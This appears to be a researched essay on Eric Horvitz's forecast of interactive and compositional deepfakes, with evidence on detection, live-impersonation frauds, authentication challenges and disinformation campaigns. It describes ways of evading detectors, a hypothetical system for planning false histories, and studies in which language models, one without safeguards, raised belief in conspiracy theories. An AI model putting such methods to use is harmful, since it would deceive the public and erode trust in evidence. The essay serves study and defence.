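# Eric Horvitz on interactive and compositional deepfakes

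## The 2022 paper and the argument it makes

A deepfake is an audio recording, image or video of a person or event, made or altered with AI, that is realistic enough for people to mistake it for a real recording. The word combines "deep learning", the family of AI methods behind the technique, with "fake". Eric Horvitz wrote in 2022 that these methods had gone from laboratory demonstrations to regular use in disinformation in about five years. In *Critical attention required on the increasing sophistication and scope of disinformation*, Horvitz (2021) defined disinformation as the deliberate use of false information to influence public opinion.

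Horvitz is an American computer scientist and Microsoft's first chief scientific officer. He has a doctorate and a medical degree from Stanford. He is known for work on probability and decision theory in AI, and has also studied how machines can hold conversations with several people at once. He served on the US National Security Commission on AI.

In September 2022 Horvitz posted *On the Horizon: Interactive and Compositional Deepfakes*, which appeared the same year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Multimodal Interaction (ICMI). The paper is an essay with no experiments, in which he forecast two kinds of forgery. An interactive deepfake is an impersonation that responds in real time to the people it is talking with. A compositional deepfake is a planned set of fabrications, spread over time and combined with real events to support one false story. Without mitigations,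 he wrote, the two threaten to move society "closer to a post-epistemic world", meaning one where fact cannot be distinguished from fiction.

Horvitz had already said much of this four months earlier, when he testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 May 2022. One part of his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2022), deals with synthetic media. He told the senators that AI tools could already fabricate content indistinguishable from real people, scenes and events, and that tools recently confined to laboratories were now widely available. An adversary could use them to invent statements by a world leader or military commander, or to fake a false-flag operation, in which an attacker makes its own act look like someone else's. One of his examples was a video from the war in Ukraine in which President Volodymyr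 Zelenskyy appeared to call for surrender. He also described the later paper's two classes of deepfake without yet naming them: impostors in video meetings, controlled by a human at first and perhaps later autonomous, and deepfakes interleaved with unfolding events.

Horvitz gave the senators his judgement about detection but no measurements. He said his team at Microsoft had started work on certifying the origin of media because it expected that "in the long-term, neither humans nor AI methods" would reliably tell fact from AI-generated fiction. He still saw a use for detection in the present, since in the same statement he asked for research money to detect and disrupt AI-enabled disinformation campaigns.

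Writers on AI policy often discuss such worries as "epistemic security", the protection of a society's ability to form well-founded beliefs and act on them. Horvitz does not put his case in those terms.

### The argument in steps

Horvitz did not write his reasoning out as a formal argument, but it comes apart fairly cleanly into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neither people nor software will reliably recognize fakes.
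2. Fakes that converse, and fakes that someone coordinates over time, persuade people in ways that a single clip does not.
3. Without mitigations, other ways of checking what happened will not make up for the loss of trustworthy recordings.
4. So society moves closer to a post-epistemic world.

The conclusion is milder than the phrase "post-epistemic world" suggests. Horvitz predicted only that, without mitigations, we would move closer to such a world, and he spent a good part of the paper on mitigations he thought worth pursuing. This caution makes the forecast hard to refute, because "closer to" has no defined threshold, and companies and governments have since taken up some of the mitigations, so nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

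The premises are easier to test. The premise about persuasion depends on how live impersonation and false histories work. The other two concern recordings in general, and researchers have gathered a lot of evidence on them since 2022.

### Can people or software recognize fakes?

Horvitz's pessimism about software drew on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Engineers train two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into images. The discriminator, which is a detector, receives a mixture of real images and the generator's output and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes, then adjusts the generator to cause more of them, and so on for many rounds. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the score

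D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

where p_real(x) and p_fake(x) are the probabilities of getting that image from the real world and from the generator. If training succeeds completely, the two probabilities are equal for every image and the score is always 1/2. At that point the best detector does no better than a coin toss. A new detector does not rescue the defender for long either, because the forger can put it in the discriminator's place and resume training.

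Real generators do not reach that limit. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) review earlier work that found fingerprints in the output of whole families of generators, including artifacts in the frequency spectrum. They also note that diffusion models now dominate high-quality image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images, then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion models are trained without a detector, so the argument from GANs does not apply to them without changes.

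Part of the argument still holds, though. The formula applies to any generator, however it was trained. As the generator's output becomes statistically closer to real footage, the best performance any detector can achieve falls. A forger with access to a detector can also adjust finished fakes to evade it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report that Horvitz co-wrote, describes attackers who learn a detector's weaknesses by observing its predictions. It cites research in which sophisticated attacks often reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%.

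Defenders can respond by retraining the detector on the attackers' images. In Microsoft's own experiments, this cut the success rate of attackers who could not see inside the detector from 41% to 2%. Young and colleagues expect retraining to help against less sophisticated attackers. They still advise companies to give detectors only to trusted partners, limit the number of queries and withhold confidence scores, because attackers can learn much more from a score than from a simple "real" or "fake".

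Their report also gives two figures for detector performance that are easy to misread. From in-house analyses, they "can speculate" that accuracy is roughly 95% for known generators and for media that nobody has manipulated to fool the detector. The other figure, below 70%, is for off-the-shelf image detectors on hard benchmarks. It comes from a 2025 paper by Shilin Yan and colleagues and measures precision, the share of flagged images that are fake. Because accuracy and precision are different measures, the gap between the two figures does not show how much better Microsoft's detectors are.

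Newer tests from outside the company are more informative. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of one person speaking in public and generated 2,420 synthetic counterparts with seven recent video models. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged muted five-second clips from this set and two older ones. They identified 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the two older sets. In a smaller study, *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of historical scenes, film material and nature.

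The share of fakes that viewers catch means little without the share of real clips they wrongly call fake, because viewers who couldn't tell real clips from fakes would label the same share of each as fake.

| Test and type of fake | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues: a still image that AI animates | 79% | 36% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues: real footage that AI extends past its frame | 49% | 36% |
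| Sarfraz and colleagues: video from a text prompt | 43% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues: Grok Imagine 1.0 (easiest model) | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Shykula and colleagues: all seven models | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Shykula and colleagues: LTX 2.3, animating a still image (hardest) | 25.2% | 24.0% |

Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% average as barely above chance, which is too pessimistic. Viewers labeled fake clips as fake more than twice as often as they labeled real clips as fake, so they could detect some difference. But as Shykula and colleagues point out, viewers could barely distinguish real clips from those made with LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download. The two studies disagree on whether animated stills are easier or harder to spot than video generated from a prompt, probably because they used different models and scenes. Sound and longer clips might also have helped the viewers.

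Software does worse than people on some of these clips and better on others. Shykula and colleagues ran nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real clip; 50% is chance. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on one of the older sets, but between 44% and 70% on the new one. The researchers then retrained one of the better detectors on clips from a single newer model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on four commercial generators that were not in its training data. It reached at least 93% on three of them and about 70% on Kling 3.0, where retraining had not helped. Much of the failure therefore came from old training data, but the choice of new data also mattered a great deal. Retraining on clips from Wan 2.2 left the average almost unchanged,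 and retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it. The LTX clips that fooled human viewers were among the easier ones for several detectors, so they do contain traces, but not ones that people can see.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 detectors on 100 still images they had chosen to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 real. The best detector, a commercial service called Neural Defend, was right 96% of the time, and the second best was right 85% of the time. Another commercial service, Hive, caught only 30% of the fakes, though it labelled no real images as fake. The median open-source detector was close to chance. The sample is small and each detector was run only once, so the ranking could easily change. Results were similar on an earlier collection of fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, where no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to the summary in *Continuously Evolving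 Deepfake Detection* (2026).

Even 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because Neural Defend wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 real pictures. If that rate held on a website where one picture in a hundred was fake, only about one flag in fifteen would be correct. Young and colleagues also describe what they call a paradox, in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so the fakes it still misses do more damage.

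On this evidence, Horvitz was right about unaided viewers, at least for the best current video, and about software not being reliable enough to settle a dispute by itself. His long-term claim is still open. Detectors trained on recent data find traces in most new fakes, but they may not keep doing so as generators improve.

### Would other checks make up for the loss?

If recordings do lose their authority, how much that matters depends on what we used them for. The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2020 that they serve as a backstop for testimony, meaning what people tell one another. On her account, as Habgood-Coote (2023) describes it in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, watching a video is close to seeing the event. A viewer need not trust the person who held the camera, and can notice things in the background that the camera operator missed. Recordings can therefore correct false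 testimony, and the chance that a recording exists gives people a reason to speak truthfully. Once deepfakes are around, a viewer has to trust whoever made the video. On Rini's view, the video is then just more testimony and can no longer serve as the backstop.

Don Fallis, also writing in 2020, reached the milder conclusion that deepfakes reduce the amount of information a video carries. In a made-up example, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, and then sees a video of it happening. If such a video is 50 times more likely to appear when the bribe happened than when it did not, the estimate should rise to about 85%. If easy forgery lowers that ratio to 5, the estimate should rise only to about 36%.

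Joshua Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, thinks that talk of an epistemic apocalypse gets the problem wrong, and he makes three claims against it. The first, which draws on the philosophers Dominic Lopes and Sandy Goldberg, is that viewers have always relied both on the camera and on a practice with rules, in which newsrooms and laboratories punish people who doctor pictures. Someone who reads a thermometer similarly relies on the people who designed and maintained it. Deceptive deepfakes break the rules of this practice, but people already broke them in other ways, for instance with misleading edits and old footage under new captions. He argues that deepfakes weaken video as evidence to some extent but do not change what kind of evidence it is.

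Habgood-Coote argues that photographic fakery is almost as old as photography. After the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of supposed spirits, the *New York World* asked in 1869: "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune that he had assembled from street views, posed actors and the pasted-in heads of real communards. In the 1930s a historian still took them for photographs of staged events. Footage of the Spanish-American War in 1898 included naval battles staged with toy boats. Habgood-Coote credits a change in the profession with restoring confidence. Journalists of the late 1890s turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and press photographers built a reputation on not faking pictures.

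He therefore complains that writers on deepfakes look to technology for remedies, above all to detection software, and neglect the reasons why people distrust the media and political institutions. This is only partly true of Horvitz, whose paper also calls for support for local and international journalism, for media literacy and for carefully balanced regulation. However, nearly all the recommendations on disinformation in his Senate testimony concerned technical certification and research.

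Some of Habgood-Coote's case is now out of date. He was right that the Zelenskyy surrender video, which Horvitz had shown the senators as a warning, was not remotely believable. The head was off-centre and its skin was a different colour from the neck. But he also argued that good deepfakes needed large image collections, expertise and a lot of computing power. By 2026, Shykula and colleagues could use LTX 2.3 to make a clip from a text prompt or a single frame in about three minutes on one specialist processor.

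The point about norms has held up better, but norms protect some recordings more than others. A newspaper can fire a photographer, but nobody can fire an anonymous account, and no editor checks a video call. The professional norms that Habgood-Coote describes also took decades to form, and a New York tabloid was still printing faked scenes in the 1920s.

Habgood-Coote has another reply to Rini that bears more directly on Horvitz's third premise. Testimony may need no independent backstop, because people can check many sources against one another. That works as long as the sources are independent. A compositional deepfake is an attempt to supply false sources that agree, so Horvitz is predicting an attack on the check that Habgood-Coote relies on. Horvitz does not need Rini's stronger thesis that the damage is one of kind rather than degree. His phrase "closer to" makes a claim of degree,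 and a large loss of information of the sort Fallis describes would be enough to support it.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do damage without deceiving anyone. Because people know that fakes are common, a person can gain an advantage by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Horvitz told the Senate that this was already happening with imagery of atrocities, and in the paper he asked for public education to cover it.

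Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published the main experiments in the *American Political Science Review*. In five surveys of more than 15,000 American adults in total, they showed people reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by hypothetical responses from the politician. Some responses claimed that the story was misinformation, either to sow doubt about what had happened or to rally supporters against opponents and the press. Both approaches raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, among both supporters and opponents. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media.

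That result counts against the idea that the mere existence of deepfakes had already made video deniable. It would also be expected if video still had the special authority that Rini and Fallis describe. The surveys predate the generators whose output viewers now fail to recognize as fake, so they cannot show whether a politician could convincingly dismiss a genuine video today. Viewers in the 2026 recognition tests called a quarter to a third of genuine clips fake, or slightly more, but the researchers had asked them to look for fakes, which people mostly don't do when scrolling through the news.

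An experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, published in 2020, is relevant to the more general suspicion. They showed versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama to a representative sample of 2,005 people in Britain. The viewers were more likely to be uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

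## Interactive deepfakes: impersonation in live conversation

The people in those experiments watched finished clips, but in a live call they could ask the person on the screen something unexpected. An interactive deepfake can respond, and Horvitz expected this to make impersonation more persuasive by giving it a stronger sense of presence. Recorded deepfakes shown in video meetings and robocalls in a politician's cloned voice play the same content whatever the listener says. An openly artificial avatar may also hold a conversation, but it doesn't pass for a real person.

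In one borderline case, a program waits for a cue and then plays a clip made beforehand. Horvitz includes this as the simplest kind of automated impostor, so his definition depends on whether the impostor reacts to the conversation, regardless of when the images were made.

### What has to work together

When a human actor plays the impostor, software tracks the actor's face and head pose, converts the actor's voice into the target's, and draws the target's face with expressions that match the words. It has to do all this fast enough that nobody notices a delay.

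Horvitz's evidence that this was feasible was already several years old. Face2Face, a prototype that Justus Thies and colleagues presented in 2016, let an actor control the pose, mouth and expressions of well-known politicians on video, in real time and on an ordinary PC. Thies later worked on neural voice puppetry, which uses only speech to derive expressions typical of a particular person and render the face. By 2020, according to Horvitz, those steps took 5 milliseconds on a single graphics card. Video at 30 frames per second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame, so rendering a talking face was no longer the bottleneck.

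Following the conversation is harder to automate. In a call between two people, a pause usually means it's the other person's turn. In a meeting of six, a participant has to work out who is speaking, whom they are addressing and whether they have finished. An avatar that answered a question meant for someone else, or stayed silent after hearing its own name, would soon attract attention. Horvitz had studied this problem with his Microsoft colleague Dan Bohus. Their 2011 paper on turns in multiparty conversation showed that good timing depends on sensing what others are doing, predicting when a speaker will give up the floor, and deciding whether to take it. Horvitz warned that an automated impostor could use the same kind of model.

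### Who controls the impostor

An actor can stay in control throughout. The actor can improvise, but each conversation occupies one person for as long as it lasts.

Automation would let one group run as many impostors as it had computers for. Horvitz imagined software that greets the other participants, nods and laughs when they do, says goodbye, and gives a short answer on cue, such as when someone calls a vote. In 2022 he described the dialogue abilities available for this as rudimentary, but conversational AI has improved greatly since then.

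He also described a mixed-initiative arrangement, in which software handles routine behavior and alerts a person to take over when the conversation becomes complicated or other participants seem confused. A single operator could presumably manage several calls this way.

Some of Horvitz's examples need very little conversation. An impostor might replace a real participant partway through a meeting, in front of a matching background, for the few seconds needed to agree to a proposal or vote on it. Other examples are far more ambitious. An adversary might fake a leader's injury during a call, with an avatar that reacts to explosions in the background. A regime might use a deepfake to show a dead leader alive and in command, but it would have to keep convincing people who knew the leader.

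### Cases since the forecast

The best-known case does not fit the definition. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee sent fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). Researchers often cite the fraud as live impersonation. *Shaking the Fake* (2024), a paper on detecting deepfakes in phone calls, attributes it to "real-time deepfake techniques".

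Police, however, had told reporters as early as February 2024 that the fraudsters recorded the videos in advance and that there was no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators that June, gives the same account. It says the fraudsters built the meeting from public footage, issued their instructions, ended the call on a pretext and continued by instant message. The two-way exchange took place in text, so the video only had to convince the employee of the sender's identity.

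In a second Hong Kong fraud, in May 2024, a fraudster posing as a finance chief spent nearly half an hour in a video meeting with a trading company's employee and told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudster played altered footage, as in the first case.

The call to US Senator Ben Cardin is a better match. In September 2024 Cardin, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, spoke over Zoom with someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister. According to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle*, the caller looked and sounded like Kuleba and asked whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Questions like this made Cardin suspicious, and he ended the call. The exchange was clearly live, but it is less certain that the caller used AI. State Department officials told Cardin it was a deepfake,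 but Stars and Stripes (2024) reported only that the caller was "probably" using the technology. It is not publicly known how the caller produced the likeness.

Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) mention two other calls in *GOTCHA*. Someone in China transferred $620,000 after a video call with a person impersonating a friend, and someone posing as a former president of Ukraine joined a recorded call with a critic of the Kremlin.

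These cases only weakly support the premise that fakes persuade people better when they can converse. Cardin was able to notice that the questions were out of character because he was in a conversation, while the Arup employee saw a recording and paid. However, successful live impersonations may be missing from the record because nobody discovered them.

Official figures do not show how much money people lost to AI impersonation in live conversation. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It logged 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost to all the cybercrime reported to it, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The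 count covers fake social media profiles and forged identity documents as well as cloned voices. The bureau thinks the true total may be higher, and a victim who never recognized a cloned voice would have no reason to mention AI.

The largest recent case is just as hard to classify. In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three men over an alleged fraud of about $129 million. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that the fraudsters used deepfake voice and video to pose as chief executives and lawyers. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, quotes an email from the indictment that an employee of a New York investment bank received in October 2024. It appeared to come from the chief executive and included a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to phone. That call would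 have been live, but a person doesn't need AI to impersonate a lawyer the employee has never met. No court has yet tried the case, and the $129 million is the alleged total for the whole scheme.

Microsoft's view of the technology has changed. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that interactive deepfakes had been "futuristic capabilities on the horizon" in 2022, and that advances in AI were now "paving the way" for real-time engagement with realistic likenesses of any individual. That is, if anything, too cautious for impostors with a human actor behind them. The GOTCHA paper describes a face-swapping method that typically needed about 4,000 varied images of the target, and says that preparing a model for a new target could take up to a week. In October 2026, Firc, Drtil and colleagues wrote in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that a single public photo and a few minutes of setup were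 enough. The public cases do not yet show a fully automated impostor getting through a meeting.

### Tests that an impostor might fail

Horvitz proposed "authenticity challenges", live tests of a participant's competence or knowledge. Simple versions are already standard advice. The Hong Kong police suggest asking a caller to turn their head, and *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) recommends making such requests at random intervals. These requests would probably have exposed both Hong Kong frauds, because a recording cannot respond to them. They are much weaker against a live impostor, because the false face copies whatever the actor does. Researchers have therefore looked for tasks that are easy for a person but hard for the software to render.

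For GOTCHA, Mittal and colleagues filmed 47 people performing eight tasks, such as turning the head, pressing a finger into the cheek and covering part of the face with a hand. They then used three generators to make fake versions. Human raters separated real from fake with an AUROC of 88.6%, and the team's own software reached 80.1%. Two existing detectors did little or no better than chance, at 50.0% and 53.7%. Covering the face with a hand exposed the fakes best. On a scale that combined visual damage with failure to reproduce the action, the fakes averaged 91% with the hand and 13% with no task. Flashing a light at the face was less useful because it led raters to mistake some genuine videos for fakes.

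In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on voices. They recorded 100 people speaking normally and under 20 challenges, then converted the recordings into 1.6 million fakes. Their software scored 56.0% on normal speech and averaged 88.7% on the ten best challenges. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they chose those ten by their scores on the same data. The average across all the challenges was about 74%. The most revealing challenges were speaking over instrumental music (98%) and speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth (97%), while clapping (51%) and imitating an accent (57%) barely helped.

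The researchers also compared decisions made by people, by software, and by the two together. On a harder set of clips, people alone were right 72.6% of the time. When they could see the software's verdict, people judging the best challenges were right 79.4% of the time, and letting the software decide whenever they were unsure raised this to 84.5%. The software alone reached 87.7%. Keeping a person in charge therefore made the decisions less accurate in this experiment, though it may still be wise when a bank is about to refuse a customer.

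### Which tests last?

Challenges that expose rendering flaws become less effective as deepfake software improves. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed asking callers to perform tasks by voice, but when the PITCH researchers tried a newer voice converter, it defeated six of that system's nine challenges. Asking callers to cover part of the face with a hand has also become less reliable. Firc and colleagues tested this in 2026 against two public face-swapping programs. Against one of them, their detector did worse when the caller covered part of the face (84.0%) than when the caller sat still (91.0%). That program was running with a feature that keeps objects in front of the face intact, which probably explains the result, though the researchers did not repeat the test with the feature off.

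Their experiment is still the most realistic of the three, because the impersonations happened live. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, appearing as themselves in 36 and with someone else's face in 72. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made five to nine random gestures. The detector's AUROC rose from 87.8% in the still segment to 98.8% across the gestures.

Some of this gain may not come from the gestures. The researchers compared one short still segment with an average over several gesture segments, and averaging over more footage is usually more reliable whatever the person is doing. No single type of gesture showed a clear improvement over sitting still. A fairer comparison would have asked people to sit still for just as long. The complete system, which also required callers to finish every gesture in time, let through 2 of the 72 impostors. It also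 rejected 4 of the 36 genuine callers, a rate of one in nine that few banks could accept.

In the same study, genuine callers typically took 3.1 seconds to satisfy the software that checked each gesture, while impostors took 4.0 or 3.6 seconds, depending on which of two face-swapping programs they used. Much of the extra time may come from processing, so it is likely to shrink with faster hardware.

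Tests of knowledge do not depend on how good the fake looks. IFEC (2025), a Hong Kong investor education body, passes on police advice to agree on a secret code word and to confirm requests for money through another channel. Personal questions can also help, unless the impostor has researched the answers. PITCH points out that such precautions suit families better than call centers, which handle millions of calls.

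Cryptography can turn the code word into something that an eavesdropper cannot reuse. In *CallShield* (2026), a system for phone calls, two parties share a secret key k in advance. During the call, one side sends a fresh random number c, and the other side's device returns

r = HMAC(k, c)

where HMAC is a standard function whose output is practically impossible to compute without the key. The first device does the same calculation and checks that the results match. Because c is new each time, a recording of an old response is useless, and a perfect copy of the voice does not help either. The devices hide these messages in the sound of the call as a watermark. The method proves only that the caller holds the key, so a thief with the key would pass, and strangers have no key to share.

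This is close to Horvitz's second proposal, multifactor identity checks before someone can join a meeting or appear in a video. However, *Discussion Paper* (2023), an article on real-time deepfakes, points out that an attacker can show real content during an initial check and then switch to the fake. Horvitz's false vote would work the same way, so a meeting that makes important decisions would need to check identity again when the vote is taken. Fraudsters can also give people a reason to skip the checks. Both the Arup fraud and the email to the New York bank presented the deal as confidential, which discourages an employee from calling a colleague to confirm it.

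Horvitz's remaining proposal was to certify live video as it is transmitted. In the attacks that Firc and colleagues tested, software replaces the camera's feed in the call with synthetic video. A camera that signed its own footage could expose the substitution, but only if the other participants refused to talk to anyone without a valid signature.

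## Compositional deepfakes: many fabrications arranged into a false history

A compositional deepfake combines many fabrications to support a false account, which Horvitz called a synthetic history. The fabrications can include staged events and live impersonations as well as fake recordings. No single one has to establish the whole account, and the deception can continue for months, whereas an interactive deepfake only has to last for one conversation.

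The key feature of a compositional deepfake is that its pieces support one another. A single fake, such as the Zelenskyy surrender video, fails once someone exposes it. A flood of unrelated fakes may confuse people, but it doesn't explain anything. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of people acting in secret, but believers can build one from real coincidences without forging evidence. A synthetic history need not allege a conspiracy, since it could instead present a deliberate attack as an accident.

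### How the pieces fit together

Horvitz's basic example is a timeline with two real events. A propagandist makes two fake recordings, dates them between those events, and then stages a later event that seems to complete the story.

Suppose a minister visits a chemical plant in March, and the plant explodes in June. Two fabricated recordings then surface, dated April and May, in which the minister appears to tell managers to hide a fault. In July, people posing as former workers protest the supposed cover-up. Anyone can confirm that the visit, the explosion and the protest took place, and the recordings falsely connect them by making it look as though the minister's orders led to the explosion.

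Don Fallis's way of measuring evidence helps explain why several fakes might be more persuasive than one. In the earlier bribery example, one easily forged video raised a viewer's estimate of guilt from 10% to about 36%. If the videos were independent, a second of the same strength would raise it to 74% and a third to 93%. If one forger made all three, the estimate should stay near 36%, because the extra two add almost no evidence. A synthetic history therefore works best on people who don't realize that its evidence has a single source.

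The true explanation is also at a disadvantage because investigators may not know someone's motive for weeks and some of what happened may be coincidence, while a forger can make evidence for whatever the story lacks. Horvitz pointed to psychological research on how people weave events into narratives and on biases in their judgement. One such bias is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than a bare one, although each added detail is another thing that has to be true. He also cited work suggesting that people turn to conspiracy theories more readily when they think their society is in crisis. But he had no experiment testing whether people would believe a synthetic history over the true one.

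Horvitz borrowed the rest of the idea from online marketing. Propagandists could write different versions of a story for different groups and test them on small audiences before releasing them widely. They could then watch the reaction and add new items anywhere on the timeline, including in the past. Some plans would succeed if people believed the false history until a vote or a military decision, even if journalists debunked it a week later.

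### Planting a story before it is needed

Horvitz also described pre-positioning, or putting false material somewhere obscure and drawing attention to it later, when events make it useful. His example was the claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine were connected to bioweapons. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine*, published in June 2022, traces the story to an English-language show by an American living in Moscow, who uploaded it to YouTube on 29 November 2021, but few people noticed. On 24 February 2022, as Russian tanks crossed the border, ten news sites under Russian control or influence published stories that pointed back to "last year's" report. Within two weeks, more than 300 Russian-sponsored sites had promoted the claim.

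The three-month-old video made the claim look like an established finding that the war had merely brought to light. The case illustrates the timing of a compositional plan, though it needed no deepfake. Ten sites publishing on the same day suggests coordination in February, but it doesn't show that the video was planted for that purpose, since someone could have found an old video and used it.

Microsoft gives two more examples. In July 1983 an obscure Indian newspaper printed an anonymous letter, later attributed to the KGB, that blamed AIDS on a Pentagon experiment. On 7 March 2022 Russian officials claimed that a maternity hospital in Mariupol had become a military site. Russian forces bombed the hospital two days later, and a Russian representative then cited the claim to dismiss the UN's concern as "fake news".

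### Could software plan the whole campaign?

Horvitz thought a system might be able to plan a false history, and named this hypothetical system adversarial generative explanation, or AGE. A user would enter a goal, a record of recent events, any events the story had to include, a production budget and a time horizon. The system would search through possible explanations, each with its own list of suggested fabrications, and rank the explanations by how persuasive they were and how well they served the goal.

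To judge persuasiveness, the system would need a model of the audience, such as what people already believe and whose motives they distrust. After release, data on the public's reaction would go back into the search. Horvitz offered no formula or prototype, but he argued that the system was feasible because researchers were making progress on its parts, including causal reasoning and commonsense inference. He added that defenders might use the same tools to anticipate false stories and warn people about them.

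Researchers have since tested some of these parts by having language models argue with people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

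One of their methods resembles the feedback in AGE. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 percentage points, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6 points. A small model that anyone could run went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one.

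Tailoring replies by giving the model information about the person it was talking to added much less, 0.4 points on average and no more than one point in any version. Telling the model to pack its replies with facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. It also made some models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from the newest version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive.

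A second group, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), studied false beliefs directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their study, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it still raised belief, but by only 4.6 points. Three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite instructions to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

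These results support the parts of AGE that write a persuasive case and learn from people's responses. They offer little support for fine-grained tailoring, at least to individuals. They don't cover the ambitious part, which is a search over whole timelines guided by a model of how a population will react.

The experiments on persuasive conversation also do not test the effect of a synthetic history. Participants agreed to talk, and those in the conspiracy experiments had picked a theory they already half believed. They saw no forged recordings spread over months. Most people would encounter a synthetic history through posts and news stories, and Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. That result supports Horvitz's premise about fakes that converse, at least in text, but does not test his premise about coordinated fakes.

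### Has anyone made one?

Horvitz's description suggests four tests for whether a real campaign is a compositional deepfake. Such a campaign would contain several fabrications, and its operators would spread them over time, tie them to real events in support of one story, and revise that story in response to the audience.

PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X, comes closest to a compositional deepfake. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Almost all of its activity took place from January 2025 onward. During Israel's war with Iran that June, the accounts posted videos of supposed unrest, then apparently AI-generated footage of crowds at banks, and then videos of people supposedly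 shouting slogans from their balconies. At least some of the balcony videos were manipulated.

On 23 June Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison. At 12:05, while the strikes were reportedly still under way, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the gate. Several international news outlets republished it as real. Half an hour after the video appeared, the accounts were telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates.

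Fittarelli and colleagues take the timing as evidence that the operators knew about the attack in advance. The video alone doesn't establish this, because the strikes had begun 48 minutes earlier and a short clip takes less time than that to generate. A second, professionally edited video that appeared within an hour of the last strike strengthens the inference.

The campaign had many fabrications, ran for months and followed real events closely. It is harder to show that the accounts revised their story in response to their audience. They moved on to water and power shortages after the war, but they may have been following the news. The fabrications also form a looser story than Horvitz had in mind. They all suggest that the regime is collapsing, but none depends on the others, and the best-known one depicts an attack that really happened.

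Storm-1516, a Russian operation, produces more fabrications but connects them less to one another. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, documented 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025. These typically used deepfakes or staged videos, some with amateur actors. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against Armenia between June 2025 and June 2026. One claimed that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan would hand over territory, another that his wife was having an affair, and another that the country would take in 250,000 refugees.

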